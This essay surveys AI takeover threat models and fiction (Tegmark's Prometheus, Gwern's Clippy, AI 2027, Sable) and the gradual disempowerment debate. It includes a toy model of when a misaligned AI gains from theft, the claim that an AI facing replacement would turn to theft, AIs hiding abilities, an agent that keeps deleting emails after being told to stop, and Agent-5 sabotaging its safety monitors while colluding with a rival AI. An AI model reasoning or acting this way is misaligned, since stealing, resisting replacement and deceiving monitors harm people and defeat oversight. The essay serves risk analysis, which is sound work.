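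Carlsmith used an example from Bostrom's book in which an AI wants to make one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking the paperclip. The takeover makes sense only if it has almost no downside for the AI. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that humans would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, it might do better not to attempt a takeover. If only a few routes to power are open, developers may also be able to train the AI to refuse those routes.

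The framework also applies to lesser offences, including theft. Carlsmith illustrated the third consideration with a person who would like to have a bank's money but still refuses to steal it. One reader suggested that an AI could instead sell its labour and buy a huge number of paperclips without a war. Another replied that this fits the framework as an attractive peaceful alternative, but would do little to reassure anyone who also fears a peaceful takeover.

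### What a thief stands to lose

None of these authors gives a formula for theft, but Shulman's comparison leads to one. The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A system owns W dollars and has a chance to steal L dollars. The theft succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the system loses everything. Suppose also that the system values every dollar equally and that honest work would bring in almost nothing during the time the theft takes. It then has W if it stays honest and an expected p × (W + L) if it steals, so theft is better when

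p × (W + L) > W, or equivalently W < L × p / (1 − p).

If the system can steal $1 million, the thresholds are as follows.

| Probability of success | Theft is better if the system owns less than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 million |
| 0.8 | $4 million |
| 0.99 | $99 million |

In all three cases, a system with $10,000 should steal and one with $100 million should stay honest. Their different starting positions are enough to separate the escaped AI from the AI that runs a company, even if both have the same goals and the same skill at theft.

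Each successful theft also brings the system closer to the point where it should stop stealing. With a success rate of 0.8, a system that starts with nothing should steal until it has $4 million. That takes four thefts, and the chance of getting away with all four is about 41 per cent.

Honest income lowers the thresholds. If the system could earn E dollars honestly in the time a theft takes, it should steal only when W is below (p × L − E) / (1 − p). At a success rate of 0.8, honest earnings of $200,000 lower the threshold from $4 million to $3 million, and with honest earnings above $800,000 the system should never steal.

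A system that tries to steal can lose its future lawful earnings as well as the money it has in the bank, W. If those earnings are worth V dollars to it today, theft is the better choice only when W + V is below the threshold. Suppose a system has $10,000 in the bank and future earnings worth $5 million. At a success rate of 0.8, it should not steal. If its developers decide to replace it tomorrow, the future earnings disappear and theft becomes the better choice, even though its skill and bank balance haven't changed.

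How fast a system can make money honestly also matters. Turning $10,000 into $1 billion means multiplying it by 100,000. At 10 per cent growth a month, this takes about 121 months, or ten years. If the money doubles every month, it takes 17 months. Stealing $1 million at the beginning would save the slower system about four years but the faster one less than seven months.

A larger capability gap makes both theft and honest earning easier. Theft is more likely to succeed, which makes it attractive to richer systems, but wealth earned honestly also grows faster, which leaves less reason to steal. An author therefore can't choose between the two routes based on the size of the gap alone.

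Rival AI systems can make either theft or honest business less attractive. If they guard the accounts and cut the chance of a successful theft from 0.99 to 0.5, the threshold falls from $99 million to $1 million, and many systems that would have stolen should now stay honest. But rivals may also slow honest growth by competing for the same customers, or impose a deadline. Suppose a system expects a competitor to dominate the world in two years. If the system's wealth doubles monthly, it can reach $1 billion with seven months to spare. If its wealth grows by 10 per cent a month, it will have about $98,500 by the deadline, so it has little to gain from honest business and may as well gamble on theft. Sotala likewise expected an AI to risk an early attack if it thought another project might win first.

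Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams were working on general AI, all within two years of one another. If the teams succeeded at evenly spaced times, each AI would have only about a week before the next one appeared. They thought an AI under this much pressure would at first behave almost the same way whether its final goal was paperclips or human welfare. They also thought an AI that cooperated with its owners would have an advantage, because it would not have to spend resources on hiding and fighting. A tight race might therefore favour a system that puts off its rebellion until it controls a large infrastructure.

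The formula leaves out a lot. An AI with copies on other computers may not lose everything when one copy is caught stealing, and if half its wealth and prospects would survive, every threshold in the table doubles. Larger thefts are usually easier to notice, so p should fall as L rises. No business can double every month for long without running short of customers. The formula also doesn't cover an AI that refuses to steal because of its training, or one that can't find honest work because no bank will open an account for it.

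It also covers only systems that steal to get richer. That excludes the factory in Christiano's 2021 story, which would not have been more honest if it had more money.

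## 2017 to 2026: Takeover stories that include lawful business

In a simple model, a system's wealth, prospects and deadline determine whether theft is worth the risk. Longer takeover stories can be compared with this model, because a writer who follows an AI for months or years has to explain who pays for its computers. Five such stories appeared between 2017 and 2025.

The earliest of these stories opens the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). In it, the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, uses an AI named Prometheus to take over the world. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, an experimental system escapes while its researcher is asleep and comes to think of itself as "Clippy", an AI villain it has read about. Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023) takes its setting from the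 Compute-Centric Framework, a report by Tom Davidson that forecasts a continuous but fast takeoff. People hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants, and Alexander considers several ways this could end.

The other two stories appeared in 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, after about 25 tabletop exercises. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI gains control of a leading company, then of the economy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell the story of an AI named Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) outlines the story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book.

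| AI system | Starting position | Capability gap | Number of systems | First resources | Later resources | When money stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (Tegmark) | Belongs to a secret team in a profitable company | Mediocre when it first earns, far beyond humans within months | One | Online piecework | Films, inventions, a worldwide group of companies | Never, because the team governs by spending |
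| Clippy (Gwern) | Escaped, with no money and no owner | An expert programmer when it first steals, beyond most humans a week later | One, in many copies, with a slower rival | Stolen cryptocurrency | Rented computers, then hijacked ones | Within days, once hijacked machines do its work |
| AI assistants (Alexander) | At work throughout the economy | Near human level, then growing for several years | Millions of copies, perhaps in 3 to 10 factions | Work that people give them | Their own earnings | Never if the law survives; otherwise once humans are too weak to resist |
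| Agent-4 and its successors (*AI 2027*) | Runs much of a leading company | Beyond the best AI researchers, then beyond everyone at everything | One, plus a Chinese rival that joins it | The company's computers | Products, investment, special economic zones | Around 2029, when most humans have nothing left to sell it |
| Sable (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A new commercial model | Able to outwit its developer, later superintelligent | One | A stolen copy of itself | Laboratories, then self-copying factories | Once the factories can supply it |

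Two of these cases deserve a close look because a single, very capable system gets rich in them without stealing money.

### Piecework, films and a world government

The Omegas have a custom-built computer cluster and the support of their chief executive. They keep Prometheus in a guarded room with no internet connection, and one Friday morning they set it to improve its own design. By nightfall, its tenth version can do about half the types of jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page.

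The team rents cloud computers to run the software that Prometheus writes for these jobs, and every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars of pay. Customers usually pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day, a return of 9 per cent an hour. At this rate, $16,000 would grow to more than $1 million in 48 hours. The team limits its earnings to about $1 million a day because the website is running short of jobs and higher earnings would attract attention.

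The Omegas consider the stock market, but new regulations limit what they could earn there, and they expect a better return from their own products. They also consider using Prometheus to hack companies for inside information and trade on it. They decide that the profit isn't worth the attention it might draw, and nobody mentions that it would be a crime.

Computer games look much better. The team expects to turn $1 million into $250 million in a week by selling a game that Prometheus designs in a day. A security specialist talks them out of it because a game needs full access to the player's computer, and the Omegas can't understand such a complicated program well enough to be sure it wouldn't help Prometheus escape. The same objection rules out most other software. Because they don't trust their own AI, they choose animated films and series, which can be worth a lot of money without being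 hard to understand.

The media company takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. The Omegas use the money to build data centres and hire engineers. Prometheus writes research reports for the engineers, who believe that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years these engineers are making better computer hardware than anyone else in the world. New companies, all secretly owned by the Omegas, announce improved batteries, solar panels and cancer drugs.

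The Omegas' business is only partly lawful. Their income comes from goods that people want. Customers get their transcriptions, viewers get films they enjoy, and the batteries work. But a prosecutor could also find plenty of fraud and corruption in the story. The Omegas open thousands of piecework accounts in the names of people who don't exist, invent film suppliers in remote towns, and pay spokespeople to repeat the cover story, mostly to hide who is doing the work. Later, Prometheus advises them on which officials to bribe, and organised coups remove the last few dictators who resist.

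Money matters to the Omegas until the end, unlike in Bostrom's scenario, where the AI needs it only while it prepares in secret. The Omegas run free news channels at a loss to win the public's trust. They rehire people who have lost their jobs to automation to work on community projects. Finally, they set up a humanitarian alliance with a much larger budget than all governments combined. Tegmark explains that the companies can afford to win so many people over because the poorest half of humanity had been earning about 4 per cent of the world's income, and doubling that would take only another 4 per cent of world income.

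The Omegas take this route partly because they want people to accept their rule. Tegmark later points out that a chief executive who cared less about elections could have told Prometheus to design weapons and taken power much faster. He also lists having human owners as a danger, because armed agents could arrest the whole team and seize the technology.

He then considers Prometheus's point of view, comparing it to an adult whom a group of five-year-olds has locked in a cell and asked to help humanity flourish. Even an adult who shared that goal would try to get out, because the children's caution would slow everything down. Prometheus knows that it could take over much faster without the Omegas, which would give other people less time to interfere. As its owners, the Omegas can open accounts, sign leases and hire staff for it, but it has to move at their pace.

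### The same weekend without an owner

Gwern's story also covers a weekend of explosive growth, and the two systems have similarly limited abilities when they get their first money. Prometheus can do half the jobs on a piecework website. Clippy is a better programmer than 99 per cent of people, but it needs another week to produce a version that matches the best human minds at nearly everything. If the capability gap determined how a system gets money, these two should have got it in the same way.

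Their circumstances are very different. Clippy is a single copy on somebody else's computer, and it doesn't know whether its developer has noticed the escape. It would do best to stay quiet and build strength for years or even decades if nobody has noticed, but waiting could be fatal if somebody has. Clippy decides to hurry, which Gwern calls its biggest mistake, though an understandable one. Readers know that the researcher is still in bed, but Clippy's estimate of the odds affects its decision as much as a real deadline would.

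Clippy steals cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars, takes over about a billion poorly protected devices, and steals another half a billion dollars when its funds run low. In between, it acts as an ordinary, if dishonest, customer and buys all the cloud computing it can get, for $50 million an hour. The Omegas would have needed 50 days of piecework to pay for one hour of this, and their media company, at $100 million a day, could have paid for only two hours a day.

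On Sunday, Clippy considers earning money honestly by starting an outsourcing company or trading shares, but "all of that takes time". By then it has a fortune and can pass identity checks by appearing on video calls with a false face, so it could have set up a business, at least under a false name. Poverty and lack of legal standing therefore no longer explain its behaviour. It avoids lawful business because it is in a hurry. The deadline it stole to meet was imaginary, but the theft may have created a real one, because the owners of the cryptocurrency noticed it on Saturday and each further day gives investigators more time to trace Clippy.

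Once Clippy controls a billion devices, other people are paying for its hardware and electricity. It soon secretly builds tiny machines that can copy themselves, and after that it doesn't need money.

Sable has customers from the start because its developer, Galvanic, has already supplied it to hundreds of businesses. It still steals a copy of itself and runs the copy where nobody is watching. Like the Omegas, it limits its own success to avoid notice. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison of the book with a video version, quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when the book came out. Sable holds back because a proof would draw too much scrutiny.

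Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable's expansion slower than they thought it had to be. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have gone straight from the start of its first chapter to its third, where Sable is a superintelligence. In that version, Galvanic would presumably have paid for the computers throughout, unknowingly financing the takeover, and Sable would not have needed to work or steal.

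### Factories by permission

*AI 2027* calls its leading AI company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. In 2026, OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion and spends about $40 billion on computing, or about $110 million a day. An AI that works there can use a good deal of that computing without raising any money.

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, its newest model, could probably survive on its own if it escaped. Agent-2 has roughly the skills that Clippy uses, but it stays. Agent-4, which arrives in September and is the first model to scheme against the company, also stays. AI 2027 suggests that it has little reason to escape, because as long as it seems loyal, OpenBrain will give it more and more responsibility, including designing its successor.

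Agent-4 almost loses this position in October. Researchers collect evidence that it is working against them, but a joint committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it, mainly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4, and the company gives Agent-5 more freedom in return for profitable products, skilled lobbying and military advantages over China.

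In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 "mostly follows the rules". By December 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but humans might still be able to switch it off, so it prefers to gain power through existing institutions. It considers crimes such as blackmail only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. The Chinese government, rather than an AI, commits the biggest theft in the story, stealing Agent-2 because China's own AI programme has fallen behind.

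In 2028, both countries set up special economic zones for factories, where the AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high salaries and a share of the profits, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and smart glasses. They mostly build more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

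How willingly people give all this depends on who they are and when. Investors are eager, and the first ones become trillionaires, which makes it easy to find sites for more zones in 2029. Workers are well paid, and later almost everyone receives a luxurious basic income. Governments agree out of fear. The American AI warns its generals about terrifying new Chinese weapons, and the Chinese AI gives its own side similar warnings, although the two AIs have secretly agreed to help each other against humans. By 2030 the zones are full, and the AI asks for permission to build where people live. Consent means little by then, because the AI already controls the government and the media and gets permission easily.

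Even the early consent depends on deception. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a formal argument that it is safe, but Agent-5 has sabotaged the systems meant to monitor it. A human manager who got trillions of dollars from investors by rigging safety checks would go to prison for fraud. The contracts, permits and investments are in order, but people would not have agreed to them if they had known the truth. In the production web, by contrast, Critch's companies can take over without deceiving anyone about their goals.

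AI 2027 says the political part of its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at lobbying and strategy than a typical corporate lobbyist. Its political influence comes mostly from trust, which OpenBrain's AI has had years to earn. Superior capability matters more in manufacturing, because nobody would invest trillions of dollars in robots only slightly better than those already on sale.

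The story also gives the AI an economic reason to stay at peace with humans for a while. By the story's estimate, the robot economy would double in size in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster if it could trade with humans. As long as trade speeds up growth, killing humans would slow it down. By late 2029 only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robots. In mid-2030, after about three months of building around people, the AI decides they are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

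The long wait fits the simple model of theft, because the AI in the story cares a great deal about succeeding reliably, and its chances improve every month that humans go on trusting it.

*AI 2027* doesn't say who holds the shares in the factories at the end, but it hardly matters. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander, who wrote much of the story's final text, expects governments to control AI companies about as tightly as uranium mines, but not to fully nationalise them. Private investors would therefore still own much of the robot economy on paper. Murphy had argued that human owners could stop an automated economy by refusing to sell it ore. In *AI 2027* the owners never want to refuse, because every sale makes them richer and every adviser they trust favours selling.

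AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, and all the events involving factories happen after 2026. The story shows that a misaligned AI could plausibly get its factories by asking for them, but it gives little idea of how likely investors and governments would be to agree.

### Millions of assistants and a handful of factions

Alexander's 2023 essay describes many AI systems instead of one, and its most peaceful scenario with misaligned AI is also the most lawful story of the five. In that scenario, AI assistants want something close to, but not exactly, what humans want. People may not find out in time, or they may know and not care, just as medieval lords relied on serfs without thinking the serfs loved them. The assistants earn money in the ordinary economy and eventually become richer than humans, but they keep to a shared system of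 law because there are so many of them with so many different goals. Humans end up like Native Americans in the United States today, who have lost most of their land and power but have the same legal rights as everyone else.

Alexander developed these scenarios partly in conversation with Kokotajlo, who gave this one only about a 5 per cent chance. The difficulty is keeping the law in place once the AI systems no longer need it to protect them from humans. Alexander sees three reasons why the United States doesn't seize the land that Native Americans still have: many people would think it wrong, the victims could do enough damage that it wouldn't be worth the trouble, and other minorities would fear that they were next. The first reason might not apply to AI systems at all, and the second would weaken as they grew stronger. The third depends on whether any AI systems would see an attack on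 humans as a threat to themselves.

That may depend on how many independent groups there are. Alexander expects only three to ten companies to be able to train the largest models. If all copies of a company's model share the same values, millions of assistants would form only a few factions, each acting almost like a single mind. These factions might make treaties with one another, as countries do, and not need courts or markets that also protect humans. If each copy had its own goals, there would be more factions and more room for humans to bargain.

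The essay includes a proposal to reward misaligned systems for giving themselves up. An AI that wanted paperclips would get a million of them, and one that wanted to be left in peace would get its own data centre with free electricity. Alexander thought this could never work on an AI that could take over the world, since it would rather do that. It might work on a weaker system whose alternative was to spend its existence under guard. Kokotajlo mainly worried that humans would break the promise, because an AI has no legal rights and couldn't sue. An AI that expected this would have less reason to confess, and perhaps less reason to obey the law in general.

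Alexander also used two real programs to make AI agents seem less mysterious. AutoGPT lets a language model write a plan and then carry out each step, and his example was a request to start an online T-shirt business. ChaosGPT was the same software with the same ability to plan, but somebody had given it the goal of destroying the world. It searched the internet for nuclear weapons, failed to get any, and tried to attract followers on Twitter instead.

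### Does one fast system mean theft?

The stories don't all fit a simple rule in which a single fast-growing AI steals and many slow-growing ones trade. Alexander's assistants fit the second half of the rule. Clippy fits the first half, as does Sable if stealing a copy of itself counts. But the first half fails for Prometheus, which improves as quickly as Clippy and starts with piecework. It also fails for *AI 2027*, where a little over nine months pass between the first AI that outdoes the best human programmers and one that outdoes the best humans at every mental task.

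A better predictor of lawful business in these stories is whether the system has somebody with legal standing who will act for it. The Omegas hold accounts and found companies for Prometheus, and OpenBrain, the US government and Wall Street do much the same for Agent-5. Clippy has nobody to act for it. Sable is a partial exception, since its developer and customers would gladly have given it work, but the copy it wants to hide from them can't ask them for help.

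Legal standing is only part of the explanation, as Clippy's decision on the Sunday shows. A deadline could have changed Agent-4's behaviour too. If two of the six committee members who voted for Agent-4 had changed their minds, OpenBrain would have stopped using it. Agent-4 might then have tried to escape, with the same prospects as Clippy and a much greater lead over its pursuers.

An escaped AI may lack an owner only until it finds someone who wants what it can offer. A reader of a later essay on takeover stories mentioned a modified version of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 escapes and works with the governments of countries weaker than the United States and China. A government can lease computers, issue documents and, if necessary, change the law. In the published version, American intelligence agencies already worry that a rogue AI might seek protection from a foreign adversary.

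### Willing helpers and ignored warnings

That later essay, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026), argues that helpers would be easy to find. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Kendiukhov objects that most takeover stories, including *AI 2027* and Gwern's, assume too much competence. The stories seem written for a sceptic who doubts that an AI could defeat a reasonably capable civilisation, so the AI in them is brilliant. Kendiukhov thinks a moderately superhuman AI might be enough, because real civilisation handles new technology badly.

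Some of the evidence comes from embarrassing accidents at AI companies. A programming error at OpenAI once reversed the signal that rated a model's answers, and the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The staff were asleep during the training and found out when it was over. At Meta, the director of alignment for the superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer when it began deleting messages and wouldn't stop.

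Kendiukhov suggests that authors write about governments that order companies to drop safety measures, companies that reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 per cent, and people who openly help a misaligned AI. Some would help because they shared its goals or found it exciting, and others for money. Kendiukhov suspects that such willing help is far more likely than an AI having to manipulate people into helping.

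With a volunteer to rent servers, register a company and receive payments, an escaped AI would quickly have what the Omegas gave to Prometheus. It would have less need to steal its first money, and it might not have to hide. It would also need an income for longer, because its research is slow and requires many experiments, which also favours regular sales or donations over theft.

But the same incompetence would make theft safer for a misaligned AI. Kendiukhov's list includes cases in which people ignore or play down early warnings, such as AI systems gathering resources on their own. If nobody acts on such warnings, an AI caught stealing loses little. In a careless world, misaligned AI might therefore do more honest business and also steal more, with less effort to conceal either.

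The objection is only partly fair. Gwern's humans are hardly competent. The researcher sleeps through the escape, the alarms don't go off, and when a government AI urges its managers to press the emergency button, they run the analysis again. A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent either. Kendiukhov's point about the helpers is stronger. In both stories, people help the AI mainly because they don't know what it is or what its goals are, and neither author considers what would happen if many of them knew and helped anyway.

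Kraus makes almost the opposite complaint about Sable. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for the AI's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with such capable AI, and expects that lost jobs, scams and accidents would have alarmed the public much earlier. Kendiukhov's examples are mistakes that somebody noticed within hours or days, so they don't settle the disagreement. An AI that needs years of income and experiments would need people to keep making mistakes for years.

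Another commenter on Kendiukhov's essay doubted that weak AI and weak defences would lead to a takeover. In this commenter's scenario, AI systems become good at hacking and fraud but not at writing secure software. Scams, viruses and faulty code make the internet almost unusable, people go back to paper, and factories mostly stop making advanced chips. AI development then stalls because hacking and fraud have ruined the economy that funded it.

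## 2025 to 2026: Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *AI 2027*, investors and governments hand factories to an AI that secretly plans to get rid of them. A few months earlier, Jan Kulveit and five other researchers had argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose control of the economy without any such plan. Economies and governments serve people largely because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all the work, that need disappears, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect economies and governments to serve people much less.

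### From wages to farmland

The economic argument starts with ordinary hiring decisions. A company replaces an employee when software does the job better or more cheaply. After earlier waves of automation, people found other jobs, but an AI that could do nearly everything would leave few jobs for people.

Most people live on wages, so as wages disappear, households account for a shrinking share of spending. Companies make what their customers will pay for, and more of those customers are governments and other automated companies. A builder who used to build flats now makes more money building data centres. Finally, the machines' owners and operators bid against households for land, energy and water, and basic goods become too expensive for ordinary people.

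This could happen without anyone's income falling. Suppose households spend 60 of every 100 dollars today and keep spending the same amount, while all other spending grows by 30 per cent a year.

| Year | Household spending | Other spending | Household share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 60 | 149 | 29% |
| 10 | 60 | 551 | 10% |
| 20 | 60 | 7,602 | 0.8% |

If rents rise in step with total spending, a family still paying its original rent in year 20 gets about a seventy-seventh of the land it had at the start. If land and food stay cheap, the family lives as well as before and loses only its influence over what companies make. Kulveit and his co-authors consider both outcomes.

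Democracies usually correct a market that fails their voters by taxing the winners and supporting everybody else. But a state that gets its money from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, according to *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper's 2025 machine learning conference version. AI may also give governments so much influence over culture and behaviour that people find it harder to organise. Both effects weaken the correction while people are coming to depend on it.

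The gradual disempowerment argument depends on weaker assumptions about AI than a takeover story does, but stronger ones about people. No system has to plan a seizure of power or gain a sudden lead, and there can be thousands of systems. But companies and governments have to keep adopting AI after the harm becomes visible, and those who would rather slow down have to fail to agree on how to do it. Critics have mostly attacked a further assumption, that the rules of property will leave most people without influence.

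### Who owns the machines?

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff forecast supplied the setting for Alexander's 2023 essay, argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies may push their pay down to little more than their running costs, and a government could tax any pay above that at more than 50 per cent. Owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them. Davidson concluded that a few people would become extremely rich but humans as a whole would not lose control.

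Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership protects people less than it seems to. One reason, which he credited to Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, is that investors can't easily buy a share of an entire economy while technology is transforming it. The most valuable new companies may not be for sale. Another commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Such barriers hurt small investors and favour the well-connected people who can invest, but they don't favour machines, which face at least as many legal obstacles.

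Kulveit also argued that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But losing property does more harm to someone who can't work. A pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry because, unlike an employee who loses her savings, she has no wages to live on. In a fully automated economy no one would have wages, so everyone would be as exposed as the pensioner.

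Kulveit's most vivid example was the British tax office. It still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the Middle Ages, but the king now has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that kings lost their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and a revolt later drove out James II, so the monarchs who followed knew what could happen if they resisted. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing a few countries by force and the others then surrendering peacefully. The objection weakens the example as a story of gradual change, but a person can still lose control of money that others keep collecting in his name.

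Davidson is right that the economic argument, as Kulveit and his co-authors state it, doesn't show that every human would lose control. But he expects only "a small fraction of humans" to own the capital that matters. For someone who owns none of it, being outbid for farmland by a billionaire's investment fund is little different from being outbid by a machine. Most of humanity could therefore lose its economic influence even if AIs owned nothing and nobody broke the law.

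### Would honest advisers be enough?

Davidson also expected leaders to foresee the danger. He thought a few dozen people would run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI assistants were loyal and truthful, the assistants would warn them, and a group that small could probably agree to stop. Shulman had made much the same objection to Critch in 2021.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised human ownership with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thinks that even an AI perfectly loyal to its user doesn't end the competition between users. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people with obedient AI to hand over more and more power voluntarily, and he knows of no good solution. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay compared humans to monkeys who have devoted human advocates and live in a valuable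 forest beside a city. The advocates can see that other people in the city care only about growth, but this doesn't give them the power to stop it.

Participants in the debate over the original paper tried to settle the matter by imagining two rival teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If this condition slows B down, and the stronger team eliminates the weaker, B loses. A critic answered, much as Christiano had answered Critch, that the condition need not slow B down much, because a loyal AI can compete just as hard.

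The size and duration of the slowdown therefore matter. Suppose A grows by 30 per cent a year. If B loses one month at the start and then keeps pace, it stays about 2 per cent smaller than A. If B instead grows by 29 per cent a year, it is 14 per cent smaller after 20 years and 54 per cent smaller after a century. B survives in both cases unless A can use a modest lead to destroy it. Competition alone therefore removes careful owners quite slowly, and the argument for rapid disempowerment depends on either a much larger slowdown or a war.

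Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. His scenario has about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of companies that adapt their models for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they spend much of what they control on things of no value to people. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so truthful AI becomes unpopular, and people take its warnings as insults. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to their own ends.

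Governments in this scenario can't agree to slow down, because neither side can check the other's AI without inspecting its data and code, and neither will allow an inspection that might leak secrets. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

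### A share for everyone

One response to concentrated ownership is to give everyone some capital. Davidson suggested that a government could tax AI once, divide the proceeds among its citizens, and require them to invest the money and spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

The rule about interest is less protective than it sounds. Suppose investments return 32 per cent a year while the economy grows by 30 per cent. A family that spends its whole return keeps its original capital, but after 20 years its share of the economy falls to 1/190 of what it was. To keep its share, the family can spend only about 2 per cent of its capital each year and has to reinvest the rest of the return. A government that wanted to preserve its citizens' influence as well as their income would need a much stricter rule.

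Any such fund also depends on future governments leaving it alone. Kulveit made this point about taxation in general, and it is the hardest problem for any plan to redistribute wealth. The best time to act is probably while governments still need their citizens' work and taxes. Davidson, by contrast, thought much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait, because people would understand the problem better once it began and would have powerful AI to help them.

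### Does it need misaligned AI after all?

Davidson's main conclusion was that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in control. Kulveit disagreed, partly because he used "aligned" differently, to mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. He accepted Davidson's conclusion if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

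Kulveit and Davidson disagree more substantially about whom the AI would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the state as an institution, with officials merely approving the AI's decisions. An AI loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects both citizens and the state to resist that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing power and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect the people, since states are supposed to do that.

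Davidson also doubted that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment while the economy was changing. If those researchers were reasonably trustworthy, they would make later systems more trustworthy. If they sabotaged the work, the story would become an ordinary takeover. This is a good reason to expect a slightly misaligned economy to be temporary, but it assumes that more research can solve the problem. Research would not settle whether a company's AI should obey its shareholders, its customers or the people who live next to its factories.

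Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by two economists that first appeared in 2025, place both kinds of catastrophe in one decision tree. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.) The tree has four probabilities:

- p₁, that somebody develops AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans
- p₂, that such AI takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere
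- p₃, that its goals are incompatible with the long-run flourishing of humanity
- p₄, that its goals are compatible at first, but it won't correct them when circumstances change.

The total is p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If every probability is one half, the two terms are 12.5 and 6.25 per cent, or about 19 per cent together. If p₃ and p₄ are both zero, p(doom) is zero even if AI takes over completely. This gives Davidson less support than it seems to, because Growiec and Prettner define alignment by humanity's welfare, not by obedience to a developer, so an obedient company that starved its neighbours would count as misaligned.

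Growiec and Prettner's account of p₂ is closer to Kulveit's. As in the production web, cost-cutting and competition push firms to leave more and more decisions to AI. Because human managers are much slower than machines, the economy can't reach full speed until they step aside. Growiec and Prettner add instrumental convergence as a separate reason to expect a takeover. They also expect one system to dominate the others, because software can copy itself onto all the available hardware. A lawful process with many competitors could therefore end with a single AI in control, as in a takeover story.

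The argument from speed, however, shows only that people can't take part in every decision, while Growiec and Prettner define a takeover as the loss of any ability to interfere. A board that met once a year to review its AI, and could dismiss it, would hardly slow the company's daily business. For the takeover to be complete, competition would have to eliminate even that annual meeting, as it does in Critch's story of the boards, or the AI would have to refuse to be dismissed.

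### Who intends the catastrophe?

Critch returned to the subject in July 2025 with *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, written with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. They sort stories in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone according to who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each category with a scenario.

| Who intends to kill | How machines or their owners gain resources | How most people die |
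|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become legal persons and earn wages | Solar panels replace farms, and people starve |
| States | Governments automate industry and buy drones | Automated retaliation grows into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies learn to supply themselves | Companies fight governments, and one spreads a disease |
| Individuals | Customers pay for realistic simulated worlds | Small groups rehearse an attack, then carry it out |
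| AI | AI-run companies do better than human-run ones | AI seizes power, wins a war and later uses up the biosphere |

None of the five stories begins with stolen money. Even the AI that intends to seize power gets its first robots at a discount from a company that wants publicity. Its first obvious crime is stealing the code of a more capable system, which it does by bribing and frightening an employee into handing it over. In these scenarios, at least, the intention to kill affects the ending much more than it affects the funding.

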